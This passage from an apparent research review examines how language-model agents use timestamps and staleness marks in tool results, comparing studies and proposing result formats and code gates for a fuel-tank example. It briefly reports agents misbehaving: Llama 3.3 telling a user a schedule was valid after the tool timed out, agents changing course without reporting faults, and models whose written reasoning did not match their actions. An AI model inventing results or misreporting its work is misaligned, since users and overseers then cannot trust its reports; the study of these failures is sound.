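The second prediction was that a mark that needs arithmetic works worse than a stated age. Cheng and colleagues tested this in a study of when models call a tool again. They built 1,864 conversations in which a tool returned information and the user later asked a question that depended on it. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. They scaled the gaps to the subject, since a share price goes out of date faster than a regulation.

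At least five people judged each version and said whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from what it already had. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 versions, just over half, on which the judges were clearly on one side. The models therefore faced only the cases that people found easy. The score averages two rates:

score = ½ × (share of "call again" cases in which the model called + share of "answer now" cases in which it did not)

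A model scores 50% if it always calls the tool or never calls it. Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored more than 65%. A model would score 65% if, for example, it called the tool again in 60% of the cases where people wanted it to and didn't call it in 70% of the others.

The timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people wanted a new call. An operator who responded to a clock this way would check more gauges, including those she had just read. Models also did about equally badly on subjects that change within seconds and on subjects that hardly change.

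Stating the elapsed time, which had helped Hua's participants, hardly improved these scores. The most likely reason is that most of the models did not use the time at all, so calculating the elapsed time for them could not help. When the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning, they cited a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases and used any word about time in at most 16%.

Models can use dates very well in a different task. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, built a store of facts that change. For example, it could contain both an older statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a newer one that he rides for TotalEnergies. Search software fetched five statements for each of 468 questions about the current state of a fact, and a language model answered from them. Murshed ran every question with and without the year of each statement.

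| What the model received | Qwen2.5 14B, no years | Qwen2.5 14B, with years | GLM-4.6, no years | GLM-4.6, with years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best matches in order of similarity | 55.8% | 95.9% | 61.1% | 95.7% |
| Current statement first, older versions after it | 32.7% | 98.3% | 68.4% | 95.7% |
| Current statement first, older versions removed | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.2% |

Without any statements to draw on, Qwen2.5 answered correctly 9% of the time and GLM-4.6 24%, so the models got most of their answers from the statements they were given. Showing the year raised accuracy by 27 to 66 percentage points when the models received both old and new versions, but made almost no difference when they received only the current version, because they had nothing to choose between.

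Picking the latest of several dated statements resembles Hua's first experiment, in which people clicked on the newer of two radar images. Both tasks only require comparing numbers. Cheng and colleagues set a harder task, in which a model with one reading has to judge whether it is too old for the purpose. To do this, the model needs to know how fast the quantity changes, as in the bound on a tank's level. When Murshed gave the models only an outdated statement, accuracy fell to zero. An agent that has called its level tool once also has only one reading, which may be outdated.

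Neither of Murshed's models is current, and both only answered questions and took no actions. Still, the effect is large enough that it is hard to argue that language models cannot use dates. Whether a date helps seems to depend on how the model has to use it.

Removing the arithmetic hardly helped the 18 models, which counts against the second prediction. But Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, and newer models have since replaced some of those they tested, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which improved most when given detailed instructions. A model that does pay attention to time might still make mistakes with "measured 13:58, now 14:07" that it would not make with "9 minutes old". The Cheng study can't settle this, because most of its models failed at the earlier step of paying attention to time.

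### Frequent false marks

None of the six studies tested the third prediction, because none gave an agent a series of false warnings followed by a true one. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* and *AgentCheck* both put a single fault into each run, so their agents had no chance to learn during a run that warnings are usually wrong.

Agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* sometimes reported problems in sound results, with a false-alarm rate of 26.8%, but this rate doesn't measure whether agents discount warnings from a tool. The study does show how agents treat warnings that are always true. In some trials without an injected fault, the simulated software returned an error of its own, such as a failed login, and agents acknowledged it 90% of the time.

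Murshed tested the effect of wrong dates on search rules rather than on language models. One rule takes the two statements that best match the question and puts the newer first. With correct dates, it put the current statement first for 92.5% of the questions. When Murshed shuffled the dates among the statements, this fell to 48.4%, about the same as ignoring dates.

The rule acted on the false dates exactly as it had on the true ones, as one would expect of a receiving system. An operator would eventually notice a false date that made no sense and start to doubt the rest. This would protect her from the false dates but could also lead her to ignore a true one. To test whether a language model behaves more like the rule or the operator, researchers could give it a long run of tank readings in which, say, 20 marked values prove sound and then a marked value is wrong. A second agent would receive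 the same final reading after 20 unmarked ones.

### Marks away from the value

The fourth prediction is that agents miss a mark that is far from the value or outside the task. None of the six studies tested this directly by moving the same words from beside the number to a header or footnote, but some of their results are relevant.

Putting a date or time near a value does not ensure that a model will use it. Cheng and colleagues put the time at the start of every message, including each tool result, but most models made little use of it. Mazumder and Lia's year field came in the same result as the population figure, and three of five agents ignored it. An operator can miss a mark because she never looks at that part of the screen, but these marks were in the model's input.

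The order of a model's input can matter as well. When the statements had no years, Qwen2.5 14B did 23 points worse if the search rule put the newer of the two best matches first than if the statements came in order of similarity. When Murshed reversed the order in which the model received the statements, the deficit became a lead of 14 points. This suggests that the model tended to treat a later statement in the list as the more recent one. Murshed ran this comparison only on Qwen2.5, and it tested the order of values, not the position of a mark. The effect also depends on the years being absent, because the model could use them to resolve the contradiction itself.

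A system can also mark stale data without the model receiving the mark. Graphiti, a program that stores facts for agents, marks a statement as no longer valid when a newer one contradicts it. In Murshed's test on 150 facts, it marked 157 of the 179 statements that had gone out of date. But its standard search ignores the marks, and the statement it listed first was current for only 35% of the questions. When the search put valid statements first, that figure rose to 83%, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B answering from the results rose from 59% to 89%.

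As on the Royal Majesty, one part of the system set the mark correctly and the next part did not read it. The mark never reached the language model, so neither a better model nor a more careful prompt would have restored it. Studies that record only an agent's final answers would count such a case as the model's mistake.

The other half of the prediction, about marks that lie outside the task, has more support. The models in Cheng and colleagues' study rarely reasoned about time when the user's question did not mention it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the agents reminded to check each result were also busy with something else. Only the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 received the reminder, and they detected 60.6% of silent faults without it and 59.6% with it.

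### Noticing and acting

The fifth prediction was that an agent may notice a mark and use the value anyway. For example, Llama said that India's current population was about 1.21 billion "based on the 2011 census". The answer included the year, so the model had not simply overlooked it, but it still presented the figure as current. An operator would make the same mistake by reporting at 14:10 that "the level is now 62%, as of 14:02".

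Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap on a larger scale in *STALE*. They built 400 scenarios in which something a user says makes an earlier statement out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user says he cycles to work every day and, months later, that he has broken his leg. The models received conversation histories of up to about 150,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word), with the two statements buried among unrelated ones.

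Each scenario came with three questions. In the cycling example, one asks whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes he does and asks for a bicycle maintenance plan. The last asks for a commuting plan for the week, and a good answer must leave out the bicycle without being told to. The best model answered 55.2% of all the questions correctly. Chao and colleagues report that models often found the new information but failed to act on it, and often accepted an outdated assumption in the user's question.

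The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this is one of the more recent tests, although OpenAI has since released two newer versions. A language model marked the answers and agreed with human markers 95.8% of the time. The 55.2% figure averages the three kinds of question, so it does not measure how often models that noticed the change went on to ignore it.

Some scenarios are also ambiguous. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. Chao and colleagues count this as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, where such scorpions are not native, but the user could also be on holiday. A model that kept "lives in Portland" would be marked wrong, although asking the user would be better than assuming either.

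The scenarios contain no explicit marks, because Chao and colleagues excluded any statement that directly corrected or withdrew the old one. They are closer to the case of the tank that should be filling while its gauge stays still, where the operator has to infer the fault. The result therefore shows a gap between having the relevant information and using it, which is wider than the one in the prediction. Agents that fail to act on an inferred fact may do better with one that a tool states outright.

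A model's written reasoning does not always match what it does next. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the Qwen3 models' reasoning sometimes ended with a plan to answer directly, but the models then called the tool anyway. The version with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) did this in 25% of all cases, which accounted for 61% of its unnecessary calls. In the three largest versions, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the rate was about 2%. This mismatch does no harm beyond the wasted call. The reverse, in which the reasoning ended with a plan to call the tool but no call followed, was rare in all sizes except the smallest, where it occurred in 3% of cases.

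*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* recorded what agents wrote separately from what they did. Agents that treated a faulty result as a problem ended the task in the expected state 55.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those that did not. The two groups had met different faults, so this comparison does not show that noticing is useless. Agents often overlooked a wrong value and usually ended in the expected state anyway, whereas they nearly always noticed a missing tool but could not work around it. Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed were more likely to recover, but after a further adjustment for the model, the difference could have been due to chance.

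The study's measure of recovery also misses some of the harm because it compares only the final state of the simulated software with the state after a normal run. If an agent reads a wrong fuel level and passes it on to the user, the software still ends up as it should, and the trial counts as a recovery. Trials with a wrong value reached the expected state 60.4% of the time, against 63.3% for two runs with no fault, but this small difference does not show how often users received wrong answers.

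The versions that reason before answering noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but they recovered no more often. An agent that changes course without mentioning a problem does the opposite of the operator in the fifth prediction, who sees the mark and carries on. Part of the pattern may come from the measurement, since the judge relied on what the agent wrote and counted a fault as missed if the agent noticed it but did not say so.

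The fifth prediction has the most varied support of the five, from Llama's answer and from the models in *STALE*, but little of that evidence involves a mark. The comparison of freshness fields came closest to including one, but it recorded only what the agent did. GPT-5.5 acted on a result labelled "high_stale" in six trials, and the published results do not show whether it overlooked the label or considered it and went ahead.

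## What the display record suggests for the design of tool results

A developer who connects an agent to the tank usually can't retrain the language model, but she can choose what the level tool returns. Suppose the agent calls the tool at 14:10, and the transmitter's last reading, 62%, dates from 14:02. The level can rise by at most one point a minute, so it may already be 70%. The site does not fill the tank above 90%. A user asks the agent to start a delivery that will add 25 points. The tank would end at 87% if the level is still 62%, but at 95% if it has reached 70%. A delivery of 15 points would fit in either case.

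The developer could write the result in five ways:

| Format | What the tool returns | What it leaves to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bare value | Level 62% | Suspecting that the reading may be old |
| Value and time | Level 62%, measured at 14:02 UTC | Finding the present time, subtracting, and judging whether eight minutes is too long |
| Value, age and limit | Level 62%, 8 minutes old, limit 2 minutes, stale | Deciding whether the task can tolerate a stale value |
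| Status only | No current level, last reading too old | Finding the level another way or telling the user |
| Refusal | Error: reading too old, request a new measurement | Requesting the measurement and waiting for it |

None of the agent studies compares all five on the same reading, so the evidence for each comes partly from accidents, experiments with pilots, and tests of agents on other tasks.

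### What each format asks of the agent

A bare value gives the agent no sign that it is eight minutes old. In the working paper *SARC-DQ*, Besanson (2026) gave four of Anthropic's Claude models a stock-ordering task in which the best order depends on the unit price. In some runs the price was wrong, for instance because it was out of date, but the record the model saw looked normal. The wrong price led to a materially wrong order in 60% of cases with the cheapest model and 62% with the most expensive, which costs about 15 times as much to run. None of the models explicitly flagged a data problem. In a pilot, an agent with a vaguer prompt made none of these errors, but only because it barely took the price into account. An agent that makes better use of its data can therefore make worse decisions when the data is wrong.

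A bare value is enough if other software guarantees that it is fresh, as in the tests where Murshed removed every outdated statement from the search results.

The main advantage of a measurement time over an age is that it stays correct however long it remains in the model's input. Dates also help models choose between several versions of a fact. But the 18 models that Cheng and colleagues tested made poor use of timestamps when judging whether a single result was too old, which is the judgment the agent with one tank reading has to make.

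The time shown with a tool result must also be the right one. For about three days, *Fetch, Read, Reuse* asked four companies' AI services every 45 minutes for the current value of eight public data feeds. On most feeds, the median answer was close to current from Google, about an hour old from OpenAI, eight hours old from xAI and eleven hours old from Anthropic. These figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers counted Anthropic's staleness from the fetch time it reports and the others' from the later moment when the value stopped being correct. A fetch time only helps the reader find out that a copy is old.

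If a result states the age and the limit, the reader doesn't have to calculate the age or know how fast the tank fills. A stated age helped Hua's participants but, on its own, hardly helped models. There is some evidence that an explicit verdict helps models more, since GPT-5.5 acted wrongly less often when old results were labelled "high_stale". *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports a similar effect in software that stores facts for agents. Removing labels like "[OUTDATED]" from an earlier test set cut the accuracy of ordinary search methods by up to 14 points. The researchers saw the labels as contamination because they let a system find the current fact without understanding time, but that is a reason for a tool designer to include them.

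An age printed in a tool result goes out of date while it remains in the model's input. If the agent returns to the result at 14:25, the printed age is still 8 minutes. The tool could print the time at which it calculated the age, or an expiry time such as "valid until 14:04", though none of the agent studies tested either. The limit may also be wrong for the task. Two minutes suits a user who needs the level to within two points, but it is needlessly strict for the 15-point delivery. An agent that sees many unnecessary marks may start to discount them.

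Returning only a status follows the example of the Royal Majesty's replacement GPS receiver, which blanked its position when it lost the satellites. It also fits the finding that the Halden crews trusted their displays less when information was wrong than when it was missing. But the tool has to report that the value is missing, because an agent that receives a blank level might conclude that the tank is empty. In the tests by Mazumder and Lia, five agents passed an average of 9.4 out of ten scenarios in which a tool returned a server error, and 4.2 out of ten in which it returned an empty result without a message. GPT-4.1 mini passed nine of the first kind and one of the second. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the size of the difference is only a rough guide. If the agent already received the 62% reading at 14:03, withholding the number at 14:10 does not remove it from the agent's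 input.

A refusal makes the call fail, and agents notice explicit errors more than nine times in ten. How well they recover depends on whether a fresh reading is available. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents reached the expected final state about as often after a timeout, when a second call worked, as they did with no fault. When a tool had disappeared, they reached it only 39.9% of the time, compared with 63.3% for runs without a fault. A refusal is like a timeout if the tool can poll the transmitter again, and like a missing tool if the transmitter is out for servicing.

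Agents can also get stuck after a fault. In as many as 22.2% of trials, they then called one tool at least three times in a row, although the calls were rarely identical. A refusal could therefore state whether another call can help and who can measure the tank by hand, but this too is untested. Even when a tool explicitly reports a failure, an agent may invent a result. In one of Mazumder and Lia's runs, a schedule-checking tool timed out and Llama 3.3 told the user that the schedule was valid.

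### Whether to keep the old value or withhold it

The dispute is clearest with the 15-point delivery. An agent that receives the 62% reading and its age can approve the delivery at once, since even a level of 70% leaves room, while an agent that receives only "too old" has to stop. The NRC similarly accepts that trained operators may use unvalidated data as long as its status is clear. The tool that reads the level also doesn't have the size of the delivery, so it can't determine which readings are too old for the job.

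Rules for removing old data also cause errors. Murshed tested one rule, of a kind common in agents' memory software, that treats two similar statements as versions of one fact and overwrites the older one. Under this rule, the current statement was missing from the top five search results for 7.1% of questions, compared with 1.5% when the store kept everything. A store that marks old statements as invalid but keeps them can recover from such errors.

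One argument for withholding the value is that a mark protects only an agent that uses it, and GPT-5.5 ignored or overrode the mark in most of its trials. Murshed's results are evidence against returning old values unmarked, but they are little evidence about marked ones. The models answered far more accurately when the search removed old versions than when it listed them, undated, after the current one, but this advantage almost disappeared when the statements included years.

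Withholding a reading has drawbacks that are easy to overlook because stopping can look safe. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a chemical plant with 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which ended in a plant stop when no agent intervened. Most of these faults were equipment failures, so the experiment does not show how often a withheld reading would cause a stop, but it shows that inaction can have serious consequences. However, a halted task is visible. Somebody will ask why a delivery has not started, whereas a wrong delivery may go unnoticed until the tank overflows.

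A rough calculation shows where the two sides part. Take 1,000 stale readings, of which 5% would mislead the agent into a wrong action, and suppose that agents ignore 60% of marks, as GPT-5.5 did. With marked values, the agent acts wrongly 30 times. Withholding prevents those 30 errors but stops 950 tasks for which the reading was good enough. In general, withholding is the better policy if:

cost of a wrong action ÷ cost of a needless stop > (1 − m) ÷ (m × i)

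where m is the share of stale readings that would mislead and i is the share of marks that agents ignore. Here the threshold is about 32. An overflow at a fuel depot costs far more than 32 times as much as sending somebody out with a dipstick, but a wrong figure in a daily stock report probably does not. The formula assumes that an agent that heeds a mark uses it sensibly, and that an agent without a value stops instead of guessing. If agents often guess, withholding loses much of its advantage.

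Results from medical agents give some support to the idea that no single policy suits every task. *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (2026) compared giving a model all the evidence from its tools with giving it none. The model diagnosed glaucoma better without the evidence, but did better with it on chest X-rays and question answering. The study concerned the usefulness of evidence, not its age, so it applies to stale data only by analogy.

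Most of the other evidence also applies only by analogy. The GPT-5.5 trials tested marked tool results directly, but they covered one scenario and never withheld the value. Murshed studied stored facts, the missing tools in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* were broken rather than out of date, and the ships and control rooms had human crews. A direct test would give agents the same 62% value in all five formats, with both the 15-point and the 25-point delivery. It would count needless refusals of the smaller delivery as well as wrong approvals of the larger one, because counting only wrong approvals would always favour refusal.

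### What to send with the number

Whichever format the developer chooses, a tool result should show the data's age since it was measured. The weather displays in the Brownsville and Bryan accidents showed the time since a provider assembled the image, and a tool that timestamps its data with the time of its reply makes the same mistake.

The age also keeps growing until the agent acts. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, divide it into two parts:

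age at action = age at decision + delay before acting

If the agent decides at 14:10 and the pump starts at 14:15, the reading is 13 minutes old when the pump starts. Merimi and colleagues use a probability for things that switch between states, because these have no fastest rate of change. If a fact changes at an average rate λ, the chance that it is still true after a time t is e^(−λt). Suppose someone opens or closes a valve once an hour on average. At 14:10, an eight-minute-old report of its position has an 88% chance of still being true, and by 14:15 the chance has fallen to 81%. Even a reading taken at 14:10 has only a 92% chance of still being true at 14:15. They call this limit the freshness ceiling, and only newer information can get past it.

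In one set of experiments, models made fictional choices, such as a restaurant for the evening, and news arrived before the choice took effect. When the decisive news reached them, the models changed their choice in 91% to 100% of cases. This suggests that giving an agent a fresh reading just before the pump starts would help more than reminding it to be careful. But two of the models, Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B, also abandoned their choice every time the related disruption would end before the choice took effect, so an alert about a fault that has already cleared might lead an agent to stop a delivery that should go ahead.

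The result should also label the value as sensed, derived or substituted. Suppose the agent reads the level and then an inflow that software calculated from the same gauge. If both look like measurements, the agent may take one as confirmation of the other, as an operator might. With a label such as "calculated from the level gauge", it could see that the two values aren't independent. This advice comes from the NRC's guidance on displays for human operators, and none of the agent studies tested it.

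When the source supplies no quality information, the tool should return "quality not reported" instead of omitting the field or filling in "good". Some OPC UA servers report every value as "Good", so a developer may have to find out which servers actually check quality. At an old site, most readings might then carry the "not reported" label, and an agent could learn to ignore it. The label would still be accurate, and code that checks the reading could treat it more strictly than the agent does.

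### Enforcing the limit in code

Where a mistake is expensive, the developer need not rely on the agent to notice anything. A program between the agent and the pump can apply the bound from the first section to each request, and start the pump only if:

last reading + fastest rise × age at action + planned addition ≤ 90

At 14:10 the 25-point delivery comes to 62 + 8 + 25 = 95, so the program rejects it. The 15-point delivery comes to 85, so the program allows it. At 14:15 the smaller delivery comes to exactly 90, and the program still allows it but rejects it a minute later. This check settles part of the dispute about withholding. The level tool can keep returning a marked value for the agent to use in reports and planning, because the program enforces the limit at the pump, where the size of the delivery is known.

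Besanson tested a gate of this kind, which checked the age of each price before an order went out. It caught all 100 stale prices, while a checker that saw only the record's contents caught none. Because the checker could not see the age, the comparison shows the value of having that information. It leaves open whether a gate works better than a visible mark. Besanson's plan included an "advisory" condition that might have tested this, but the main results compare the gate with the checker.

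When the gate detected a stale price, it substituted a known good one from a separate store. The average loss from stale prices fell from $134 to about zero, although losses without the gate varied so much that their true average might also have been zero. Across all faults, the gate recovered none of the loss. A silent change of unit, which the gate did not check for, accounted for 83% of the recoverable loss. When Besanson erased the time information, the gate largely lost its ability to catch stale prices. A gate should therefore reject a reading with no measurement time, or at least refer it to a person. Anyone who later uses a replacement price also needs to be able to see that it is a substitute.

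In the simulated chemical plant, Vyas and Mercangöz had language models propose actions, such as starting a spare pump, and compared several ways of checking the proposals, including fixed rules in code and a second opinion from a model. The fixed rules allowed a change to a controller's target only if, among other conditions, the controller's measurement had been verified, and they did not accept the model's own diagnosis as evidence. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, 13 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop without checks, seven with the fixed rules, and 15 when a second call to the same model judged the proposals. With each of the other three models, five to eight scenarios ended in a stop when the proposals were checked.

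Someone still has to set the limits on how old data can be. *ChurnBench* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions from business data, describes a system that stores these limits outside the prompt, in a table that software reads. Software licence assignments expire after a day, prices after seven days and contract terms after thirty, while consumption figures always come live from the source. The table also records when each kind of data was last refreshed, and an auditor can inspect it more easily than a model's judgement. The researchers measured this system but do not claim that it beats the alternatives.

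There is even less evidence on stale readings in industrial control. *ADMITBench* (2026) applies fixed checks to the advice that language models give about industrial plants, but lists stale and conflicting evidence only among planned tests on a simulated chemical plant. Mazumder and Lia suggest timestamp checks in the software around the agent but did not test them.

No age limit enforced in code would catch the stuck tank gauge, because it sends a new reading every few seconds. A strict limit can also stop many agents at once when a shared feed fails, much as market makers' programs paused together in the flash crash.

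### Marks that disappear in wrappers

All of these formats depend on the status reaching the code that writes the tool result. This is usually a *wrapper*, a small program that calls a database or device and turns the reply into something the agent can use. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 biological resources in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. A language model compared the resources' documentation and proposed possible faults, an agent ran queries to provoke them, and two of the researchers checked the results by hand.

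They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. In 52 of them, the resource's own API left something out or altered it, and in 25 the wrapper did. The most common problem was missing data or fields. ClinVar, a database of human genetic variants, sends a field that shows which laboratories' submissions count towards its overall classification of a variant. The wrapper dropped this field, so an agent could not tell which submissions counted. This is like passing on the tank's 62% without the flag that shows someone typed it in. Another wrapper removed the identifiers an agent would need to look up the same genome in a second database and check the result.

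A wrapper can also pass on a mark that the agent doesn't know how to interpret. ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins bind to DNA, gives each site a score of −10 × log₁₀(Q), where Q is a measure of statistical significance. A score of 50 means a Q of 0.00001. The agent interpreted the score as a general level of confidence.

The audit shows that such losses occur in working tools, but not how common they are, because the researchers chose resources with signs of trouble in their documentation and the number of failures depends on which faults the model proposed. The agent usually reported loud failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention silent ones, such as a list the wrapper had cut short.

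Two published descriptions of systems that give plant readings to language models also leave open whether the models receive data-quality codes. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test rig with three fluid loops and a ChatGPT-based assistant that interprets its readings for operators. Its account of the OPC UA link that carries the readings gives the software and the sampling rates, including ten times a second for the most important readings, but does not mention status codes. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that plan recoveries from plant faults. Its list of operating data includes levels, flows, valve states, alarms and detected faults, but no quality codes.

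Both systems may keep the codes even though their descriptions don't mention them. It is best to treat this as unknown, like the quality of a reading with no mark. In the system that Vyas and colleagues describe, fixed checks test each plan against the plant's limits, and a safety system takes over if the agents find no valid plan in time. But a bad plan could pass if the checks used the same stale level reading as the plan.

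Shortening a tool result can also remove its data-quality marks. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* found that models answered less accurately from a fact compressed into a subject, a relation and a value than from the original sentence. A wrapper that reduces "62%, entered by hand while the transmitter is away" to "tank level 62" removes the information that would have changed the decision.

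Singh and colleagues recommend automated tests of whether such qualifiers are preserved in transit, and the developer of the level tool could run one without a language model. She would set the tank's status at the source to "uncertain, last usable value", call the tool, and read the text it returns. If the text shows only 62%, some program along the way has dropped the status. She would need to rerun the test whenever one of those programs changes, because an update can remove a field without causing an error.
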